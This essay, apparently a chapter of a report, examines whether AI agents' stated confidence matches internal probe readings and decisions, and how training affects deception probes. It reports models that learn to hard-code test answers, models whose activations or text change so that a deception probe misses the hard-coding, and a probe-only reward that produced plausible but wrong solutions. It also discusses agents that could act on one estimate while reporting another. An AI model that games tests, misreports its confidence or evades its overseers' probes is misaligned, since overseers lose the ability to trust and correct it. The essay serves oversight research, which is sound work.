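The researchers measure confidence as the probability the model gives each option as its next token, and the model outputs the most probable option. It therefore passes exactly when passing is more probable than the best answer, so measuring a shift in confidence between the two is almost the same as measuring the decision. The steering vector has a similar weakness because the researchers built it from cases where the model strongly or weakly preferred answering to passing. It may therefore represent a general willingness to answer as well as confidence in being right.

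In the last part, the researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100 percent. In the model they fitted to its choices, GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or pass when

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

At 80 percent confidence, that gives a threshold of 46 percent. Anyone who assumed GPT-4o was following the instruction exactly would have concluded that its confidence was 46 percent.

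### Two signals and one report

A model's stated confidence and its actual chance of being right might depend on different parts of its activations. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found signs of this in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. They had each model solve each problem 50 times, using a prompt that didn't mention confidence, and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers. In a separate prompt, they asked the model how confident it was that it could solve the problem, told it not to try, and trained another probe to predict the number it gave.

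In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55 percent of the variation in accuracy and 85 percent of the variation in stated confidence. The cosine similarity between their weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

A map with two directions shows what this could mean. Let a point on the map stand for the agent's activations during the database merge. Its position from west to east tracks the chance that the merge loses no data, and its position from south to north determines the forecast the agent states. If the point is 0.4 units west and 1.73 units north of the centre, then

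probe reading = sigmoid(−0.4) = 0.40,

self-forecast = sigmoid(1.73) = 0.85.

A riskier merge would shift the activations along the direction the probe reads and lower its reading, but the agent would still say 85 percent. A prompt written in a confident tone might shift them in a perpendicular direction, raising the forecast without affecting the probe reading.

In this sketch, the east-west position has no connection to the agent's reply. The agent isn't deceiving anyone, because nothing in it compares the two positions or depends on what the overseer will believe. Training could easily fail to build such a connection, since models get far more practice at solving problems than at assessing themselves, as Miao and Ungar note.

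A deceptive agent could have the same two positions, but it would use the east-west one to decide what to do. An overseer could test for that by pushing the point east or west. If the agent's actions changed and its words didn't, it would be acting on one estimate and reporting another, which would be a good reason to investigate. If neither changed, the probe might have found information that the agent doesn't use.

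Miao and Ungar steered only along the direction for stated confidence. On mathematics problems, this moved Mistral-7B's average stated confidence from 65 percent down to 23 or up to 99. They built the steering vector by comparing replies to the same question under 11 different prompts, one of which told the model to give numbers below 20 for most problems. The vector may therefore work much like an instruction about which number to state.

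They conclude that poor calibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". Their evidence shows that a probe can predict accuracy from the activations and that the stated confidence can change separately, but not that the model uses the accuracy signal. They also used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer each reply, which cut Mistral's ECE from 0.351 to 0.033. This shows only that steering can make a model repeat a good probe's estimate.

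The right angle is also less surprising than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with 4,000 dimensions are typically almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 1/√4000 ≈ 0.016 in size. Two probes with weights at right angles can also give correlated readings if the features they use tend to occur together.

Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted either stated confidence or accuracy, then tested how well they could still predict the other. Predictions of stated confidence kept 96 to 99 percent of their fit, and predictions of accuracy kept 72 to 96 percent. The two signals are therefore largely separate, with some overlap.

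The cosine also depended on how the researchers measured the directions. When they compared average activations instead of probe weights, it reached 0.26 for a model that rated its confidence without solving the problem. When the model had to do both in one reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, though in a different layer. An overseer may therefore get a better forecast by asking for it separately from the work.

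### An agent whose plans researchers could change

All of these experiments concern whether an answer is right. For the effects of actions, some of the clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a small neural network that had learned the game by trial and error.

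The researchers trained one set of probes to predict, for each square on the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Another set predicted the agent's own steps. The labels came from what happened in the rest of the game. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that a layer of the network keeps for that square, yet it did far better than a probe that saw the board. The predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

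Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plans. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the direction for the first move along the long route at the square where it starts. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random directions of similar size instead.

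| Layer | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random directions varied widely, but the probe directions did much better on average in every layer. Like the probes on coding agents, these probes were trained only on what happened. The interventions show that the agent acts on the predictions these probes detect.

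This agent doesn't use language, so it has no self-forecast to compare with the probes. The relevant activations were also unusually easy to find, because the network's layout matches the board. The researchers decoded effects the agent was trying to bring about, whereas a medicine shortage would be a side effect. An agent that didn't care about shortages might predict one correctly and place the same orders anyway, so an intervention that failed to change its orders wouldn't prove that it had no expectation.

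### What models do with the probabilities they state

Outsiders can't change the activations of a closed model, but they can compare its words with its choices. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) made an early comparison of this kind, using the probabilities models assigned to the next token. When asked for the chance that a fair die would land on a particular face, the larger models nearly always gave the right answer. But when models had to complete a sentence saying which face the die landed on, they tended to favour 1.

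The completions did better than the stated answers when the text said that the roll was even. They mostly ruled out the odd numbers, while the stated answers were often wrong. Mondal and colleagues call the next-token probabilities "revealed beliefs", but these probabilities describe which text is likely to follow. A novelist who knows that a die is fair may still favor some numbers when choosing a roll for a scene. An agent may likewise be very likely to write "all tests passed" because reports usually end that way, even if it expects some tests to fail.

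Decisions are better evidence. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, February 2026) tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical problems, with 200 cases each. The model stated the probability that a patient had a condition in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the patient's condition, knowing its decision as well shouldn't help predict whether the patient is ill. In a statistical test, the decision did add information in all 16 combinations of model and problem, though usually only a little. Adding the decision reduced the average squared error of predictions by about 5 or 6 percent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15 percent for Llama. Rescaling the stated probabilities didn't remove the effect.

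Yamin and colleagues take this to mean that the models have information that their stated probabilities leave out. Noise could explain part of this result, because the probability and the decision came from separate conversations. Two blood pressure readings predict illness better than one because each is noisy. In the same way, a decision based on fresh reasoning can add information even when the stated probability is honest. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's stated probabilities and decisions generally predicted each other better when both followed from the same piece of reasoning.

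Yamin and colleagues also tested whether decisions shifted consistently as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations, the result was borderline in six, and Llama's decisions about fever failed the test. Both of these tests work without knowing the model's preferences, but they can't show which probability it is acting on.

### Working out a probability from a choice

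To get a number, an overseer has to attach stakes to the choice. In the database case, the agent could merge the tables immediately or check the merge first. Let L be the cost of losing data, C the cost of checking, and p the probability that the merge loses nothing. To keep things simple, assume that a check always prevents the loss. Merging immediately then has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, so an agent that minimises expected cost skips the check only if

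(1 − p)L < C, or p > 1 − C/L.

If losing data costs $5,000 and checking costs $2,000, the agent should merge immediately when p is above 60 percent. If checking costs only $1,000, the threshold is 80 percent. An agent that skips the $2,000 check but pays for the $1,000 one is acting on a probability between 60 and 80 percent, which matches neither the 85 percent it stated nor the 40 percent the probe read. A $500 check would not distinguish between those two probabilities, because it raises the threshold to 90 percent and the agent should check in either case.

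This calculation assumes that the agent cares about losing data as much as the overseer says it should. If the agent instead treats the loss as twice as bad, at $10,000, the thresholds become 0.80 and 0.90. The same two choices then imply a probability between 80 and 90 percent, so the agent's stated 85 percent looks sincere. The choices show only whether (1 − p)L is larger or smaller than C, so a wrong value for L leads to a wrong estimate of p.

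In a medical example from Yamin and colleagues, a model that doesn't ask a patient follow-up questions may be overconfident about its diagnosis, or it may be giving weight to not burdening the patient. GPT-4o's 77 percent threshold for answering is ambiguous in the same way. If a right answer is worth 1 and passing is worth 0, the threshold implies that a wrong answer is worth −0.77/0.23, or about −3.3. GPT-4o may have been weighing errors that heavily, or it may have been acting on a lower probability than the one the researchers measured.

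How a choice is presented can matter too. Smolin and Wilder offered models bets that won r points if an event happened and lost one point if it didn't. Such a bet is worth taking when the event's probability is above 1/(r + 1), which is 33 percent for r = 2 and 5 percent for r = 19. They also presented the same decisions as probability thresholds and as penalties for errors. GPT-5.6 Terra switched its decision at nearly the right probability in all three versions. Weaker models often required a higher probability before taking a bet, so an overseer would infer different probabilities from equivalent questions.

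An overseer can avoid part of the problem by offering the same reward for two different events. The agent could choose to receive the reward either if the merge loses no data or if it wins a random draw with a 60 percent chance of success. How much it values the reward no longer matters, and it should choose the merge only if it thinks the merge is more than 60 percent likely to lose no data. This works only if the agent wants the reward, trusts the draw and has no other reason to prefer one option.

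If choices like these imply a forecast of about 85 percent, the agent's actions match its words, and the probe is measuring something the agent doesn't act on. If they imply about 40 percent, the overseer shouldn't rely on the stated forecast, but still can't tell whether the agent is lying or is poor at putting its internal estimate into words. An agent that recognised the test could also make choices that fit a false forecast. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass their tests.

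The study of passing on questions comes close to comparing all three readings. For Gemma 3 27B, it recorded the model's stated confidence, a probe's estimate of whether its answer was right, and its decisions to answer or pass. After controlling for stated confidence and the model's answer probabilities, the probe's remaining signal predicted passing with an AUROC of only 0.51. The model didn't seem to be acting on hidden knowledge of whether it was right. But the probe detected little such knowledge in the first place, separating right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of just 0.59. The same test would be more informative on a model such as GLM-4.5-Air, whose probe clearly ranked forecasts better than its stated confidence did.

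## What training does to probes and self-forecasts

Researchers tested nearly every probe described so far on the same version of the model they had trained it on. But developers keep training their models, so an overseer may have to use a probe trained on an earlier version. Training can also change the agent's self-forecasts, especially if developers reward it for forecasting accurately. Some researchers have made a probe's output part of the reward, which may improve the model's behaviour or make the probe unreliable.

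### Rewarding accurate forecasts

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara used reinforcement learning to improve a small agent's forecasts. The agent attempts each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the text of the higher-scoring attempts more likely. At every step the agent states a probability c that the run will succeed. When the run is over, each forecast earns 1 minus its Brier score. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is therefore

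1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²,

which is highest when c = p, just as an honest forecast gives a person the lowest expected Brier score. On a task that the agent completes 20 percent of the time, stating 20 percent earns 0.84 on average, stating 50 percent earns 0.75 and stating 90 percent earns 0.35. Herrmann and Levinstein's doubt about paying language models for honesty has less force here, because the reward changes the model's weights whether or not the model cares about it.

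The reward in the live experiments also had a small extra term to keep the forecasts spread out. In the simplest version this term was 0.4c(1 − c), which is largest at 50 percent. Adding it moves the best forecast from p to

c = (p + 0.2)/1.4,

so an agent with a 5 percent chance of success does best by stating 18 percent. The agent trained this way stated 16 percent on average, while about 5 percent of its steps came from runs that succeeded. The reward itself probably explains most of the overconfidence that remained.

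Hathidara trained four versions in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks.

| Measure | Before training | After training, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053 to 0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044 to 0.054 |
| Pooled AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Within-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |
| Success rate for the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 56% to 66% |

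The results in the first two rows are less impressive than they look. About 20 percent of the runs succeeded, but failed runs are longer, so only 5.7 percent of the untrained agent's steps came from successful runs. An agent that stated 5.7 percent every time would have a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054. The trained agents did at best slightly better. As Hathidara acknowledges, much of the improvement in calibration came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds.

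Training taught the agent to recognise earlier which tasks it tends to fail, which is also most of what early probes on coding agents detect. The gain in pooled AUROC can't come from learning a single average. Before training, the agent's most likely reply at the first step was exactly 50 percent on all 64 tasks in one check. After training, its first-step forecasts ranked runs with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70. But it got no better at telling apart runs of the same task. On tasks with both outcomes before and after training, the within-task estimates fell slightly in all four versions, though none of these changes was statistically significant and each rests on only 7 to 13 tasks.

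In a second environment, the text game TextWorld, within-task AUROC over the first three steps was only 0.506 after training, although it had risen by 0.070 in a comparison on shared tasks. An agent rewarded only for writing its forecasts in the right format reached 0.517.

Training the forecasts can also make the model's indecision between possible next words a worse predictor of success. Before training, this indecision predicted success better than the model's forecasts did. In a separate experiment on recorded runs, training lowered its AUROC from 0.67 to 0.40 in TextWorld and from 0.81 to 0.43 in WebShop, so the trained model tended to be more decided on steps that led to failure. Hathidara didn't train any probes, so it is unclear whether they would also have become less accurate.

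A self-forecast trained this way can come close to matching a probe, as it did in the mathematics model that had learned to state calibrated confidence. Their agreement is then weaker evidence that either is right, because both learned from recorded outcomes and will share any errors in the record, such as shortages that nobody traced to the ordering rules.

### Drift under ordinary training

Training that rewards only success at a task can still change what a probe detects. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) gave models short programming tasks whose prompts show the test that the code has to pass. If the test checks that a function returns 28 for the input 2, a model can earn the reward by hard-coding the answer, which means writing a function that always returns 28. Other tests, hidden from the model, check whether the function works.

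They trained their deception probe on chats in which the assistant gives a true or false answer, is asked "Did you respond truthfully?", and replies "Yes". The probe reads the activations at that "Yes", which is a lie when the answer was false. Before reinforcement learning, the probe was good at separating hard-coded functions from genuine ones, even though its training examples had nothing to do with programming.

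Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no probe in the reward, taught models to hard-code answers. It also changed their activations in ways that could make the probe miss the hard-coding. Taufeeque and colleagues call this change representation drift. A new probe trained on the programming tasks themselves could still detect hard-coding, so the activations still contained the information.

The old probe may have been reading the model correctly. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the change as one of belief, and the trained models were also more likely to call hard-coding acceptable when asked. If a model now treats hard-coding as legitimate, a probe for deception could correctly read "not deceptive" while the code still fails the hidden tests. Similarly, the database agent might come to count a merge as safe whenever the automatic checks pass. Its forecast and the probe reading could then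 both rise towards 85 percent even though merges had become no safer.

Some probes go out of date much faster than others. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes on small models fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project for a Stanford University course, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found much less drift. They trained a half-billion-parameter model for 100 steps on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarding correct solutions. On the trained model, a correctness probe fitted before this training had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.982 for a new probe.

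Even a large change in the activations can leave a probe's rankings largely intact. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models built from those bases. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but on the main set of requests the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If the direction turns by an angle θ and nothing else changes, a probe that keeps the old direction captures cos θ of the distance between the two groups. At 35 degrees that is 82 percent, which is usually enough to tell the groups apart if they were well separated to begin with.

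Tsatsos left out reinforcement learning because the available models trained that way had barely changed from their base models. So his result doesn't contradict the drift that Taufeeque and colleagues found, but it does show that an overseer shouldn't discard a probe just because the activations have changed.

AUROC also can't reveal a shift that affects every case equally. Suppose training adds the same vector to all of an agent's activations, and this raises the probe's weighted sum by 1. A case that used to get a reading of 0.40 had a sum of −0.41. Its sum is now 0.59, and

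sigmoid(0.59) = 0.64.

The ranking of cases is unchanged, but in the database example the gap between the probe reading and the agent's 85 percent has shrunk from 45 points to 21. An overseer who saw only the two readings might conclude that the agent had become more candid.

The position where a probe reads activations also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for information about a text's authorship before and after the later stages of training. Probes that read activations within the text still worked nearly as well when carried over to the later model. At the last position before the answer, even probes fitted to the same version of the model did worse after training in four of six model families, on at least one set of texts. A probe that reads activations just before an agent states its forecast may therefore need checking more often than one that reads them on the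 task description.

### A probe in the reward

Instead of waiting for drift, developers can use a probe to shape the training. Taufeeque and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever their deception probe gave an answer a high score. They also penalised the model for moving away from the word probabilities of the original model, a common safeguard known as a KL penalty. For one answer, the total is roughly

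reward = test passed (1 or 0) − λ × probe score − β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model).

Models can learn to evade a probe while continuing the behaviour the probe should detect. To distinguish this from honest improvement, Taufeeque and colleagues also ran each answer through the original model and applied the probe there. They used hidden tests to check whether the function was genuine, which gives four possible outcomes.

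| Outcome | Code | Probe on the trained model | Probe on the original model, same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Genuine | No alarm | No alarm |
| Open deception | Hard-coded | Alarm | Alarm |
| The activations have changed | Hard-coded | No alarm | Alarm |
| The text has changed | Hard-coded | No alarm | No alarm |

All four outcomes occurred. The changed activations came from drift, with or without the probe penalty, while the penalty encouraged the changed text. The last outcome looks the same as honesty in the two probe readings, so Taufeeque and colleagues warn that developers need other checks to rule it out.

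Training produced honest models when both penalties were high enough. With β at 0.1, training with the deception probes did so reliably, and the resulting models performed about as well as models trained without any incentive to hard-code. A rough calculation suggests why β matters so much. If the original model would write a certain hard-coded answer once in 22,000 attempts and the trained model writes it every time, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 22,000, or about 0.1 × 10 = 1, which equals the reward for passing the test. The penalty is very small for a genuine solution that the original model already wrote often.

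These conditions may be hard to meet elsewhere. The original models could write the short functions honestly, so they had a good alternative to hard-coding. If the original agent almost never does a job well, a strong KL penalty could also suppress the honest behaviour the developers want.

### Does the training push on the activations?

*The Obfuscation Atlas* includes a theoretical argument that a penalty of this kind gives a model no direct push to change its activations. Write π(y) for the probability that the model produces the text y, and R(y) for the reward. The probe reads the model's own activations, so R depends on the weights too, and the full gradient of the average reward has two parts:

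average of R(y) ∇log π(y) + average of ∇R(y).

The first part of the gradient makes well-rewarded text more likely, while the second would change the activations so that the same text scored better. Standard policy-gradient methods, which developers use for most reinforcement learning on language models, compute only the first part. They treat the reward as a fixed number, so the gradient passes through the probabilities of the sampled tokens but not through the probe.

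In this example, two functions both pass the test, with λ = 0.5 and no KL penalty. The genuine one has a probe score of 0.1 and gets a reward of 0.95, while the hard-coded one has a probe score of 0.9 and gets 0.55. The average reward is 0.75, so the update makes the genuine function more likely and the hard-coded one less likely. It does not directly train the model to lower the probe score for the same hard-coded text. But if another hard-coded function happens to score 0.1, it also gets 0.95, and the update favours it as much as the genuine one.

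One critic objected in 2026 that this is not very reassuring. Reinforcement learning is designed to optimise things that have no usable gradient, and it works. Moving the probe from the loss to the reward may make the process slower and noisier, but a model that deceives without setting off the probe would still get the highest reward. The critic imagined a probe so good that only one answer in 10,000 was both deceptive and undetected, and argued that long training would still find such answers. At that rate, a run that samples 128 answers at each step would produce one about every 78 steps, and rewarding each one would make the next more likely. The critic also considered the experiments too short to settle the matter.

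Defenders replied that the text a model writes is separate from the activations behind it. Someone could transform all the vectors inside a network, undo the transformation wherever later calculations read them, and leave every output the same. A reward for certain texts doesn't favour either version of the network. Each update also compares answers from the same weights, so it can reward one text over another but not one way of encoding the same text.

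The reply is right about a single update, but the critic is worried about the effect of thousands. Over that many updates, ordinary drift could happen to lower the probe's score on hard-coded answers. Those answers would then escape the penalty, and later updates would reinforce them. The model would learn to hard-code without triggering the probe, even though the gradient never passes through the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues found that honest training is possible under strong penalties, which does not rule this out under weaker penalties or in longer runs.

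Researchers also disagree about which method does more damage to other probes. In the comments on *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (Nanda, 2026), one reader worried less about putting a probe in the reward than about training through it, because the reward passes no gradient through the probe. Another guessed that using the reward is worse, because reinforcement learning might find behaviour that defeats many probes, while a gradient through one probe will probably defeat only that probe.

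*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) provides some evidence on the direct route, in which the gradient passes through the probe. When the probes stayed fixed during training, the penalty for harmful answers fell to zero, but the answers remained harmful. When the researchers kept refitting the probes to the changing model, its behaviour improved. On questions that put the model under pressure to lie, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New linear probes fitted after training still separated honest from dishonest answers with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99.

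That last figure comes from held-out examples of the same kind as the probes' training data, with answers that other people had already labeled honest or dishonest. It shows that the model still represents the difference, but not that a probe would catch the lies the model continued to tell, which may be the ones that the training had most trouble detecting.

Keeping the probe out of training doesn't guarantee that probes will keep working. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a small model to prefer the less toxic of two replies. A new probe fitted after training had an AUROC of 0.770 when an ordinary text classifier had chosen the less toxic replies, 0.926 when one probe had chosen them, and 0.992 when ten probes had. The experiment was run only once and its results were noisy, so this order might not replicate. Wehner and Fritz also cite a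 2025 study by Gupta and Jenner in which reinforcement learning made standard linear probes fail, though some other kinds of probe still worked.

### A frozen copy and a student project

Another safeguard is to run the probes on a model that isn't being trained. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this approach at Goodfire to reduce false claims by the open model Gemma 3 12B. When a probe flags a claim as probably false, the model has to maintain, retract or correct it. Two other probes grade the retractions and corrections, and their scores become part of the reward. During training, these probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's output, so changes in the trained model's activations can't directly affect the reward.

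The model's text can still affect the probe, so Prasad and colleagues multiplied the probe's score by separate ratings for whether the text was legible and on topic. The full system made 58 percent fewer false claims than the original model. According to Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, 10 points of this reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from corrections inserted into the text, which help the model avoid further errors, and most of the rest came from repairs to individual claims. The inserted corrections reduced false claims by 25 points even with the untrained model, so most of the 58 percent reduction did not come from training on probes.

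The probes still worked after 360 steps of training. Choosing the best of 32 corrections worked equally well whether the grading probes read the original model's activations or the trained model's. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the desired behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, but say further optimisation could change this.

A probe on a frozen copy protects the reward from drift because it doesn't read the trained model's activations, but this also makes it less useful for finding out what the agent expects. The frozen copy processes only the text, so its activations can't contain anything the trained agent worked out without writing it down. If further training had taught the ordering agent to foresee shortages that the original model couldn't, a probe on the frozen copy would miss them.

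This kind of training went very badly in a student project by Yeung and Ramaswamy. Each puzzle was to find a calculation that uses three or four given numbers once each and reaches a target, so a program can check every solution. The correctness probe was excellent, with an average AUROC of 0.93 even among attempts at the same problem. It did so well because it read the activations at the end of the reasoning, when the solution was nearly settled. Picking the attempt with the highest probe reading out of 16 raised accuracy from 55 to 67 percent.

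The probe's reading then served as the whole reward, with no check of the solutions. The table shows the results over 100 steps from two starting points. The correctness score is 1 for a correct solution and 0.1 for a wrong but readable one.

| Starting model | Probe reading, start to end | Score for correctness, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Already trained on correct solutions | 0.45 to 0.99 | 0.57 to 0.32 |
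| Not yet trained that way | 0.47 to 0.99 | 0.30 to 0.17 |

The models ended up writing solutions that looked good but had wrong arithmetic. In the original data, careful-sounding reasoning often accompanied correct answers, and the probe had evidently learned to detect style as well as correctness. An overseer's probe could also learn to detect style if agents tend to write neater plans for changes that succeed.

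This project also took its readings from a reference copy, but the students reloaded that copy from the latest version of the model every round, so it was only one round behind the model in training. That probably wasn't the main problem, because a copy frozen from the start would still have processed the misleading text. It seems more important that Goodfire's reward included extra ratings and that its model could often score well on the probe honestly, by retracting a claim it was unsure of. The students' models were also about a twentieth of the size of Goodfire's.

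Their best remedy was to multiply the probe reading by the correctness score. A wrong solution then earned at most 0.1, however high the reading, and the collapse didn't occur. But this requires a way to check the result, and an overseer who has one has little need for the probe.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that the probe's direction influenced behaviour after training but not before. At one steering strength, the trained model was 8 points more accurate when steered along this direction than along a random one. With only about 100 cases, that difference is less than one and a half standard errors, and at another strength the model was 5 points less accurate than with a random direction. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

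### What retraining can repair

Most of these probes detect deception, correctness or harmful content. None of the experiments tested how training affects a probe that predicts the later consequences of an agent's actions. A deception probe that still works after training may help an overseer judge whether the agent means what it says about a medicine shortage, but it doesn't give the probability that the shortage will happen. The results on drift probably apply to a shortage probe too, since it would be a weighted sum of the same kind of activations.

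Drift is often easy to repair. Dingeto ran the same texts through the old and new versions of a model and fitted a formula that converts the new activations into the old ones. This needed no labels, and it restored the old probe's performance in all nine cases tested. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the performance lost to drift, and recovering the rest required a more general conversion. An overseer could do this after every update if someone has kept the old model or its saved activations.

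Researchers can also reuse old labels with a new version of the model. Whether a database change lost data, for example, doesn't depend on which version processes the record of it. Researchers can run the records of past jobs through the new model, save its activations and refit the probe using the known outcomes.

Neither repair covers a change in what the agent does. After training, it may make kinds of mistake that never appear in the old records, and only new outcomes can show whether the probe detects them. New outcomes are also the only way to find out whether a reading of 40 percent still means 40 percent on the agent's current jobs. Measuring a success rate of around one half to within 5 points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about

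1.96² × 0.25/0.05² = 384 runs.

Probes for rare harms require more data. If 2 percent of ordering changes cause a shortage, 1,000 changes provide about 20 examples of shortages.

Collecting 384 test results for coding agents might take an afternoon. The hospital has to wait weeks to learn whether a change caused a shortage, so if its supplier updates the agent every month, many of the outcomes will come from a version that is no longer running.
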